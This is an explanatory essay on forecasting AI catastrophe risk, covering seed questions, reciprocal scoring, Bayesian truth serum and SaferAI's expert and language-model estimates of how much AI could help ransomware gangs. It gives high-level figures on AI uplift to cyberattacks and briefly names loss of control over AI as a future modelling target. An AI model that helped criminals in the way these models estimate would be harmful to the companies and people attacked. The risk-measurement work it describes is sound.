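In the institute's later project with 22 participants, both sides thought that AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, their median estimates imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned participants. Dividing medians is a crude method, and it ignores that capabilities arriving earlier leave more time for something to go wrong before 2100. Still, a panel could answer a hundred questions about AI benchmarks without testing most of the disagreement between the two groups.

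Organisers could add seeds that test judgements about harm:

| Possible seed | What it mostly tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a named benchmark next year | Forecasting capability | Results on different benchmarks move together |
| Cost of a specified cyberattack in a controlled trial | Capability, and how easily people could use it | A trial leaves out attackers' motives and many real defences |
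| Number of reported incidents of one type next year | Harm from present capabilities | The count changes when reporting does |
| Time from a tool's release to its first documented misuse | How quickly capability leads to harm | There are few cases, and some misuse stays secret |
| Financial losses from incidents next year | Severity of harm | A few large incidents can decide the total |

Incident counts look like the closest match to the targets, but questions about them need careful wording. Open Philanthropy warns that analysts may be unable to check a long-range forecast if the information is secret or untrustworthy, or if nobody still measures the quantity reliably by then. Even a forecast for the next few months can become impossible to check, as the turtle question in the Great Barrier Reef study did when the counting method changed. For AI incidents, organisers could name one database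 and its inclusion rules in advance, but forecasters would then partly be predicting how diligently people report incidents, which is a different skill from predicting harm.

A cost estimate avoids the reporting problem because the organisers can run the trial themselves. They could ask experts how much it would cost a small team to break into a test network, with and without an AI system. The difference between the two costs would show how much the system helps, which is closer to the target than a benchmark score. Some trials would produce results too dangerous to publish, though, and reviewers would then have to trust the organisers' scoring.

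Conditional questions could connect capability to harm more directly. An organiser might ask how many incidents of a given type a database will record in the year after an AI system first passes a certain test. Such a question resolves only if a system passes the test, so the organiser would need to write more questions than the panel's scores require. The questions the 22 participants chose as cruxes could also serve as seeds, but a good crux isn't necessarily a good seed. A question whose answer is obvious to any competent person would change few people's estimates of the danger but might still reveal an expert's overconfidence.

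When a study spans several disciplines, Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seed questions from each discipline or, if resources allow, separate panels with their own seed questions. AI researchers could then estimate when a capability will arrive, weighted by their performance on benchmark questions, and specialists in security or public health could estimate the harm, weighted by their performance on incident questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has already set up panels on AI progress and on biological risk from language models, and in November 2025 it introduced a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Repeated forecasts from the same people could show whether skill lasts from one year to the next, which a single workshop can't.

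Seed questions about harm would still come mostly from small incidents, because large ones are rare. The ice sheets pose the same difficulty. A specialist may predict next year's cyberattacks well because banks and hospitals will probably recover from them much as they did last year. In a catastrophe, recovery would fail in ways it did not last year. No seed question available today could test who is good at predicting whether civilisation would recover from such a catastrophe. An analyst could use performance weights for the steps that have suitable seed questions and publish each expert's answer separately for the question of whether civilisation would recover.

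## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

When no seed question resembles the target, an analyst may still want to reward experts for careful, honest answers. Economists and psychologists have designed scoring methods that compare each expert's answers with other people's. Analysts can also compare an expert's answers with one another, or with earlier events that do resolve.

The argument for rewarding forecasters is that forecasting takes effort. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that people who are paid the same whatever they say have no financial reason to look for information before answering. Promising to pay them after a catastrophe doesn't help, because nobody expects to collect the money.

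Organisers can use an ordinary scoring rule even if they will check only some of the answers. Lehmann's example is a panel that estimates whether ten studies will replicate. Participants have reason to answer honestly as long as somebody might repeat at least one of the studies. So an organiser who can afford one cyberattack trial could ask about ten possible trials and pick one at random to run. This only works if an answer might be checked, so it can't be used for forecasts of human extinction.

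### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. It has worked well in a computer game where two players label the same picture, but it discourages people from using what only they know. Lehmann imagines a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types only "lynx" because the other player probably can't identify the species.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single partner with a group of forecasters with strong records. The organisers divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person gives a forecast, and the larger the squared difference between that forecast and the other team's median, the smaller the person's prize. The organisers can then use the median of all the forecasts as their estimate.

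The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, that answer should be the most accurate one.

Forecasters could also settle on a worse answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win the prize if all three give the same answer, whichever it is. Serious modelling becomes the best strategy only if everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard and they all expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

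Forecasters of catastrophe may not expect this. In the paper's mathematical model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so their best answer is a weighted average:

forecast = (aT + bM) / (a + b)

T is what the forecaster believes, M is the average forecast they expect from the others, and a and b are the weights they put on the truth and the prize. The model sets T equal to M, so the honest forecast is also the best one for winning the prize. But suppose someone believes that the risk from AI is 20% and expects the others to say 1%. That person would answer 10.5% if they cared equally about the truth and the prize, and close to 1% if they cared mainly about the prize.

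Private information creates the same temptation. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that someone on the other team has probably found the information too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help with a secret test result at an AI company, because the secrecy would keep it from all 50 people.

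### How reciprocal scoring has performed

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people on an online survey platform to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners.

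The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

| Prize for | Error of best guesses | Error across five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Closeness to real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |

For best guesses, trying to match superforecasters worked about as well as trying to match the truth, and both worked better than a lottery. Across all five percentiles, the people scored on real outcomes did slightly better, but this measure is a poor guide. It adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the truth, which favours narrow ranges, and the people scored on real outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions.

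Lehmann objects that participants predicted a separate panel, which the instructions described as very accurate, so this was not a test of two groups predicting each other. The superforecasters on that panel were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which gave them an ordinary incentive to be accurate that no panel forecasting the year 2100 could have.

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller study with two teams, each made up of about a dozen strong forecasters. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The two teams ranked the 13 options similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

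This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the prize rewarded agreement. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as placing a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low on the list. It gave less support to the forecasters' choice of a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although the orders researchers studied were often less strict.

### Bayesian truth serum

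In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers without favouring the majority, which he called Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. Someone who chose answer k receives

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of the panel that chose k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers, and p_j is the person's own prediction for answer j. The first term is positive if the person's answer was more common than the panel predicted. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction of the panel's answers and negative for any other. Organisers can give the sum more or less weight.

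Suppose ten experts say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 1%. Four say yes, and each predicts that 40% of the panel will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

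The experts who said yes score higher, although they are in the minority, because their answer was more common than the panel expected.

The scheme encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. People therefore tend to expect their own opinion to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, so they expect a better score for stating it than for hiding it. The proof assumes that people reason this way from a shared prior, and that the panel is large enough for one person's answer to barely affect the share of the panel giving each response. In a panel of ten, each person's answer changes a share by ten percentage points. Other researchers have since designed versions for small groups.

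The score depends only on how common an answer is, not on the reason for it. The four experts who said yes would score 0.42 whether they had read a sound report that the others hadn't seen or a false one.

### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Bayesian truth serum is one of many schemes, often called peer prediction, that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. *Collective Revelation* describes one that also adjusts for some participants being better informed. In many of these schemes, people can earn money without thinking about the question if they all give the same answer. Designers often prevent this by asking many similar questions and looking for patterns across the answers. That approach suits tasks like labelling thousands of images better than a single question about extinction.

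Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, because the evidence for them is sparse and weak. He blames this mainly on the schemes' complexity. People who can't see how their answers affect their pay have no reason to change those answers, and researchers struggle to explain the schemes to participants in experiments.

Lehmann describes a more encouraging result for small probabilities, from a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues. People whose forecasts of unlikely events were scored against a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than people with no incentive, and about as accurate as people scored with the Brier score.

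Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays people according to its own final forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

payment = r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

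where q₀ is the previous person's forecast, q is the person's own, and r is the final one. Suppose someone raises the forecast from 1% to 2%. They gain about 0.011 if the final forecast is 3%, but lose about 0.003 if it is 1%. Anyone who just repeats the previous forecast earns nothing under this formula, which removes the easy money from giving the same answer as everyone else.

The final forecaster has seen the most evidence, so the market uses that person's forecast in place of the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if everyone else is honest, nobody gains by lying. The proof requires forecasters to share a prior and to have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Panels on AI risk probably fail both conditions, because the two camps start from different priors and many experts rely on the same sources. The team left tests of the market on real people to later work.

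### Checking whether an expert's answers fit together

Analysts can check an expert's forecasts for contradictions without paying anyone. They ask for several related probabilities and see whether all of them could be right. For example, human extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, since extinction is one such catastrophe. Likewise, extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100.

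A forecaster's conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each condition, must also average to the forecaster's overall probability. Yael's forecasts on the METR crux in the AI project pass this test. Weighting the probabilities of catastrophe given a yes and a no gives 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, which matches Yael's overall estimate.

Someone whose probabilities contradict each other would accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose an expert gives an event a 3% chance of happening by 2050 but only a 2% chance of happening by 2100. The expert should be willing to buy for 3 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens by 2050, and to sell for 2 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it happens by 2100. The expert then loses 1 cent if the event does not happen by 2100, 1 cent if it happens by 2050, because the two payouts cancel out, and $1.01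 if it happens between 2050 and 2100.

Even careful instructions don't prevent all such mistakes. In the 2021 survey, Karger and colleagues explained that each percentile had to be higher than the one before. Of the 1,479 people who completed the survey, 72 still broke this rule on at least two questions and were excluded.

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Consistency shows even less, because someone can be consistent while giving every disaster a probability of zero, or while putting the chance of extinction at 90% by 2050 and 95% by 2100. Analysts will learn more if they ask the related questions on different days, since people who see them together can make the numbers agree without thinking any harder about the risk.

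### Linking a catastrophe to an earlier indicator

Experts can also say in advance how much an event in the next few years should change their long-term estimate. Suppose the event is an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion of damage by 2030, and an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. The expert thinks there is a 60% chance of such an attack if the catastrophe is going to happen, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

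Bayes' rule says how far the estimate should move:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the attack if catastrophe / chance of the attack if no catastrophe)

The old odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. If there is an attack, the expert multiplies them by 60/20, or 3, which gives new odds of 0.158 and a probability of 13.6%. If 2030 passes without an attack, the expert multiplies the old odds by 40/80, or 0.5, and the probability falls to 2.6%.

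The table shows what happens if a sceptic and a more worried expert agree on the 60% and the 20%.

| Catastrophe, before | Chance of an attack | Catastrophe, if attack | Catastrophe, if no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 22% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 28% | 43% | 11% |

An attack would triple the odds for all three, but the sceptic's probability would still be only 0.3%. The sceptic would need five independent indicators of this strength to go above 10%.

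Organisers could score the forecasts of the attack, but these differ far less than the forecasts of catastrophe. An attack would favour the most worried expert over the sceptic by a ratio of only 28 to 20, or 1.4. An indicator can therefore change people's estimates considerably but provide little evidence about whose estimate was better.

The attack also would not test the 60% and the 20%, which are judgements too. If the chance of an attack without a later catastrophe were 50% rather than 20%, the ratio would be 1.2, and the 5% estimate should rise only to about 6%. Recording these numbers beforehand is still useful, because organisers can later check whether experts changed their estimates as they had said they would. Participants in the AI project were poor at predicting how their estimates would change.

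Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them in a severe epidemic. The forecaster may still believe that masks save lives. Similarly, an expert might estimate a higher risk of catastrophe if governments sign an emergency treaty on AI, without thinking the treaty would do harm.

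Organisers also have to decide which indicators to ask about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests testing how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements of how informative a question is. This could help organisers choose among hundreds of possible indicators, but it would show only which questions a panel considers important.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

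The main objection to scoring people against one another is that they can all be wrong in the same way, in which case the scoring rewards the shared error and penalises anyone who avoids it. In the 2020 study, the forecasters' median estimate of American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the median of their 95th percentiles was 300,000. The country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths for the year by the end of September 2021. A forecaster who had expected this many deaths would have earned more by giving a lower number.

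It's unclear whether reciprocal scoring caused the error, since there was no comparison team working for prizes based on real outcomes. But the scores couldn't have revealed the error. Coherence checks couldn't have either, because forecasts can all be too low and still be consistent with one another.

Defenders can reply that these payments are only meant to make people work hard and say what they think, and that accuracy has to come from choosing skilled forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues describe much of the research in similar terms, saying that organisers without access to the truth can at best compare people's reports in ways that make honesty a good strategy. This is a reasonable defence of the payments, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in *Reciprocal Scoring* that the method can produce accurate forecasts of unanswerable questions.

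There is some evidence that the payments increase effort. In the 2021 survey, people offered prizes for matching superforecasters spent about seven minutes longer than the control group and gave more accurate forecasts.

The evidence on honesty is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Bayesian truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. But seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, with an average difference of about 15%. As reasons, four forecasters said the other team might be biased, and three said it might lack information they had.

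Lack of effort may not be the main problem with forecasts of catastrophe. The sceptics in the AI project worked hard, and their estimates still hardly moved. If experts might be hiding their real views, collecting answers privately, as IDEA does, is a simpler remedy than a payment formula that few of them would understand.

Karger and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that even modest improvements in forecasting, limited to the next one to five years, would be valuable because so many lives are at stake. Many questions resolve within that time, so researchers could test whether the improvements are real, but they couldn't test in the same way whether the improvements extend to forecasts for 2100.

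A variant of reciprocal scoring avoids paying people to agree with a single group. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China in 2021 and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would predict. An organiser could similarly ask people to predict the median estimate of each camp on AI risk, and ask separately for their own estimates. The scores would show who understood both sides, and nobody would lose money for disagreeing with either.

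## Structured elicitation for models of AI risk

In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, began using IDEA to estimate how much AI could help cybercriminals. Cybercrime suits this method because attacks happen constantly, and police forces and security companies publish figures on them. The researchers also wanted estimates for AI systems that nobody had built yet, so they linked each estimate to performance on a benchmark, which can be run on any new system.

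### From a hacking puzzle to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study that used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The puzzles come from competitions, so the fastest human team's time on each one roughly measures its difficulty.

The experts imagined a crime group that had used targeted phishing emails to get into a large company and now had to build and install malware. The organisers told them that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated in another study. For each of five puzzles, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these puzzles.

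The exercise took place in a two-hour online workshop. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise. The organisers invited 20 people, and nine attended. Two left after an hour, and the organisers removed the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the harder puzzles therefore come from five people.

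The experts worked in two separate groups. For the first four puzzles, the table shows the average of each group's individual answers after discussion.

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

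Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that could solve the harder puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that real malware development is messier than solving isolated puzzles, and that few people know how to use AI effectively for it.

Each group seems to have settled on its own argument without hearing the other's. On the fourth puzzle, the gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points before discussion to 25 afterwards. Group B's members agreed closely with one another, but only two remained by then.

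The 25% baseline may also have held the estimates down. IDEA's designers advise organisers to withhold such figures until after the first round to avoid anchoring. The experts needed some baseline to judge how much AI would add, but they could have estimated it themselves first. Some participants, however, reported feeling inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

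Even so, one expert's estimate fell from 45% on the second puzzle to 40% on the third, because the third seemed more tedious than creative. An AI system that could solve the harder third puzzle could presumably also solve the second, so its help should be worth at least as much. The expert may have been judging the puzzle's usefulness instead of the system's ability.

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30% to 35% chance of success with the AI systems of the time, and 40% to 65% with a system that could solve the whole benchmark. They conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

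### A full model of one type of attack

The pilot covered one step of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's method for estimating the total damage from misuse. The method breaks this estimate into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

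They also made the question more precise. Experts in the pilot had asked whether the AI system could solve a task reliably or just once. Under the new wording, the system solves the named task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails on anything harder.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine types of cyberattack but uses human experts for only one of them. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

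Before asking about AI, the team estimated the yearly damage without it:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities for the separate steps of an attack. The estimate of ten gangs also came from a chain of assumptions. The team started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. They assumed that roughly a third were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. More cautious or more generous assumptions gave anything from 1 gang to 40, so the baseline is uncertain even before accounting for AI.

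Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers call this a convenience sample, meaning one chosen by availability. The experts estimated ten factors, such as the number of gangs and the chance of getting into a company's network, at each of five levels of AI capability. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with written reasons, in each of two IDEA rounds. Superforecasters led the online workshop between the rounds.

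To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, giving all nine experts equal weight. Each calculation uses only one person's answers, which avoids the inconsistency of combining a panel's answers step by step and preserves the disagreement between experts.

### One factor, from benchmark to dollars

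The initial access factor is the probability that a gang gets into the company's network. The team linked it to BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked its 47 tasks by difficulty, mostly by asking a language model, and had a cybersecurity expert check part of the ranking.

The best system for which the team had results had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in order from easiest to hardest. To turn this into a single level of capability, the team added the five ranks, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

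The values in the next table come from a panel of simulated experts, which estimated the same factors as the nine people. The last column shows the baseline damage multiplied by the change in this one factor.

| AI available to the gang | Most likely chance of initial access | Yearly damage if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $102 million |
| Best system tested | 66% | about $113 million |
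| A system that can solve every task | 77% | about $130 million |

The experts were judging a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do the 14 easiest tasks. The real system had solved only two of those tasks and three much harder ones, with three attempts allowed at each. A system with such uneven abilities might help a gang more or less than the hypothetical one.

The human panel had not rated the 14th task, so the team instead used the hardest of the easier tasks that the panel had rated. The team gives this task's rank as 13th in one place and 16th in another. If it was 16th, the team should have used the task ranked third under its own rule, and the human estimate for existing AI is probably too high.

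Initial access also has a limited effect on the total. Gangs already gain access 60% of the time, so even if AI made it certain, the damage would rise by only two-thirds. The number of gangs has no such ceiling, so a large disagreement about it matters much more.

### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

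The workshop notes explain some of the disagreement. On the number of gangs, some experts thought technical skill was not the main obstacle to joining the business, since one ransomware supplier had required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to build on old, freely available ransomware code. On the number of attacks, some thought AI would do the most time-consuming work, while others thought gangs would hold back to avoid attention.

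One of the sharpest disagreements was about whether victims would pay. Many experts found it hard to say what an AI system's skill at hacking puzzles implied about its skill at negotiation. One argument was that the two skills had been closely correlated in earlier systems but were becoming less so as companies trained AI more heavily on technical tasks. The team had linked this factor to Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledged that neither benchmark was a good fit.

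The combined human estimate of total damage was so skewed that at least three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. The high results had a large influence on the mean, so on its own it gives a poor idea of what most of the panel's answers implied.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but it ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts with low correlations may be over- or underconfident. This is possible, but unlike a calibration score, the test doesn't compare estimates with true values. An expert with good evidence that the others lacked would also score badly, while one who shared the group's mistakes could score well.

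Some answers suggest that the task was too long or confusing. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value one third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

### Simulated experts

One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. For the other eight types of attack, the team replaced these experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it profiles of five professionals, including a malware analyst and a network defender, and prompted it to reason as each one. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

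The elicitation had only one round because the simulated experts' answers had not improved when they were allowed to revise them. This differs from human panels, probably because the five profiles all use the same language model and so have no separate knowledge to share.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When factors are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the total about one-eleventh as large. The human panel expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

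Close agreement on the probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both panels saw the same baselines, and many of these were already high, which left little room to disagree. Language models also learn from what cybersecurity experts write, so they may repeat the experts' mistakes.

Murray and colleagues report that, in other tests, the simulated estimates followed the difficulty of Cybench puzzles and changed sensibly when the attackers or defenders became more skilled. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two human groups, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when the groups disagree. Estimates of the same AI systems' effects differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the team based them on two different benchmarks, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

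The puzzle test comes closest to using seed questions, because the language model had to predict solving times that the researchers already knew. But those times had been published, so they may have been in the model's training data. A language model might have memorised most of the answers to a set of seeds, far more than the one or two a human expert might remember. It would then get excellent calibration and information scores on the seeds without any skill at judging the targets, whose answers nobody has written down.

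A safer test would deny the language model internet access and use questions whose answers became known only after its training ended. Even then, the five profiles' scores would not be independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, five profiles would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, and 50 would provide hardly more. Giving extra weight to the best-scoring profile would mostly reward luck. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may have been too similar.

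The simulated experts also contradicted the question's premise more often than the people did. They sometimes estimated that AI would help less if it could solve a harder task, although the prompt said that it could solve all the easier ones too. The team suggests that the language model's estimates of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers.

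A more serious problem is that the width of the simulated experts' ranges partly explains why existing AI appeared to reduce the expected damage in two of the nine types of attack, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' own reasons were that AI tools could mislead attackers or get in their way.

For quantities, the team calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

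Suppose the baseline estimate of damage has a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 80, giving a mean of 20. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but lowers the highest to 20, the mean falls to 10. This halves the expected damage even though the expert's estimate implies that AI makes no difference to the most likely outcome. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the apparent benefit of AI in these two cases may be mostly an artefact.

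### Seeds, evidence and later checks

None of the three panels meets all the conditions that made IDEA and the classical model credible on ordinary questions.

| Panel | Seed questions | Shared evidence | Possible later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware pilot | None | Shared materials, but separate discussions | A trial of malware development with and without AI |
| Nine ransomware experts | Practice exercises, but no weights based on scores | Shared materials and a joint workshop | Yearly damage, and trials of some steps |
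| Simulated experts | Tests with known answers, possibly memorised | All profiles draw on one language model | The same, plus a comparison with new human panels |

The team did test one human reviewer, whose job was to check the baseline figures. They replaced three of the twelve probabilities he was given with false ones, gave false reasons for them, and he objected to all three. Murray and colleagues say this shows that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The result is good evidence that he read the figures critically, but the test covered only one person and three false figures, and spotting a planted error is different from estimating something unknown.

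Better seed questions are available for ransomware than for most AI risks. An organiser could ask the experts how many companies of a certain size a named security firm will report as ransomware victims next quarter, or what share of those victims will pay the ransom. The answers would show who understands the criminal market, but not who can judge what a more capable AI system would add to it.

The experts could share their arguments easily, but much of the relevant evidence is hidden from all of them. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims stay silent to protect their reputations. Published figures also conflict. For the share of victims who pay a ransom, the team found several estimates of around 30% and a survey figure of 56%. The survey figure may be higher because companies answered about their worst attack.

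### What incident data could now test

Murray and colleagues chose their scenarios with the next 12 months in mind, and criminals have now had access for about a year to AI at least as capable as the systems the team assessed in October 2025. The estimates for that level of AI are therefore the first that could be compared with events. The method's designers propose this kind of check, and say that a risk model's assumptions need review if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent yearly figures show no effect.

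The ransomware model assumes that, before AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time, which implies 128 successful attacks. Analysts could look for a rise in successful attacks by counting victims of the right size that gangs have named or investigators have identified. Testing the separate factors would be much harder, because failed attacks mostly go unrecorded. If each gang made 400 attempts and succeeded 3.2% of the time, there would still be 128 successful attacks.

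The count would also have to rise a lot before anyone could attribute the change to AI. In one large survey of companies, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a year, with no suggestion that AI was responsible. Police operations can change the figures quickly too, as the disruption of LockBit, a major ransomware supplier, did in 2024.

For the best AI systems of October 2025, the simulated panel's 90% interval for total yearly damage from the ransomware scenario runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, so almost any plausible result would fall within it. Yearly data could more easily distinguish between the two panels, because their estimates differ so much. A large increase would favour the human experts, and little or no increase would favour the simulated ones.

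Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because the risk models assume that attackers have full use of AI without its safeguards and don't include defenders' responses. If damage stayed flat, the experts might have overestimated what AI can do for criminals, or companies might have improved their defences in time. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to record whether attackers used AI, and for which steps.

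Comparing different types of attack would avoid some of these problems. With the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts expected damage to increase most, proportionally, for simple phishing and invoice fraud, and not at all for ransomware against large companies. If they were right, losses from phishing and invoice fraud should have grown faster than losses from ransomware against large companies. Changes that affect all cybercrime would mostly cancel out in this comparison, but the effects of a police operation against ransomware gangs would not.

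### What the researchers want the numbers to do

Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrative, not a forecast, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements and improve the estimates, which is difficult when people say only that a risk is "significant". They think the results may already help with relative judgements, such as which attacks or defences deserve attention first.

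The first aim is realistic. A critic who thinks there are 40 relevant gangs instead of ten can change that number and see the baseline damage quadruple. The second aim needs more caution. Comparisons between types of attack can be wrong too, as the two apparent reductions in damage show. They also depend mainly on simulated experts, because human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one type of attack.

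Researchers also use IDEA for horizon scans, in which participants rank emerging issues by how much attention they deserve. These rankings contain no probabilities, so researchers cannot measure how well calibrated the participants were. The rankings can still be useful for choosing what to study, and for now the cyber risk models are closer to that kind of guide than to a tested forecast of damage.

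Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually compare such estimates with limits on acceptable risk, as aviation authorities do for equipment failures. They also intend the method to cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Biological attacks have been so rare that the record provides little more than an upper limit on the baseline. Loss of control has no pre-AI baseline, so experts would have to estimate the whole risk instead of the amount that AI adds.
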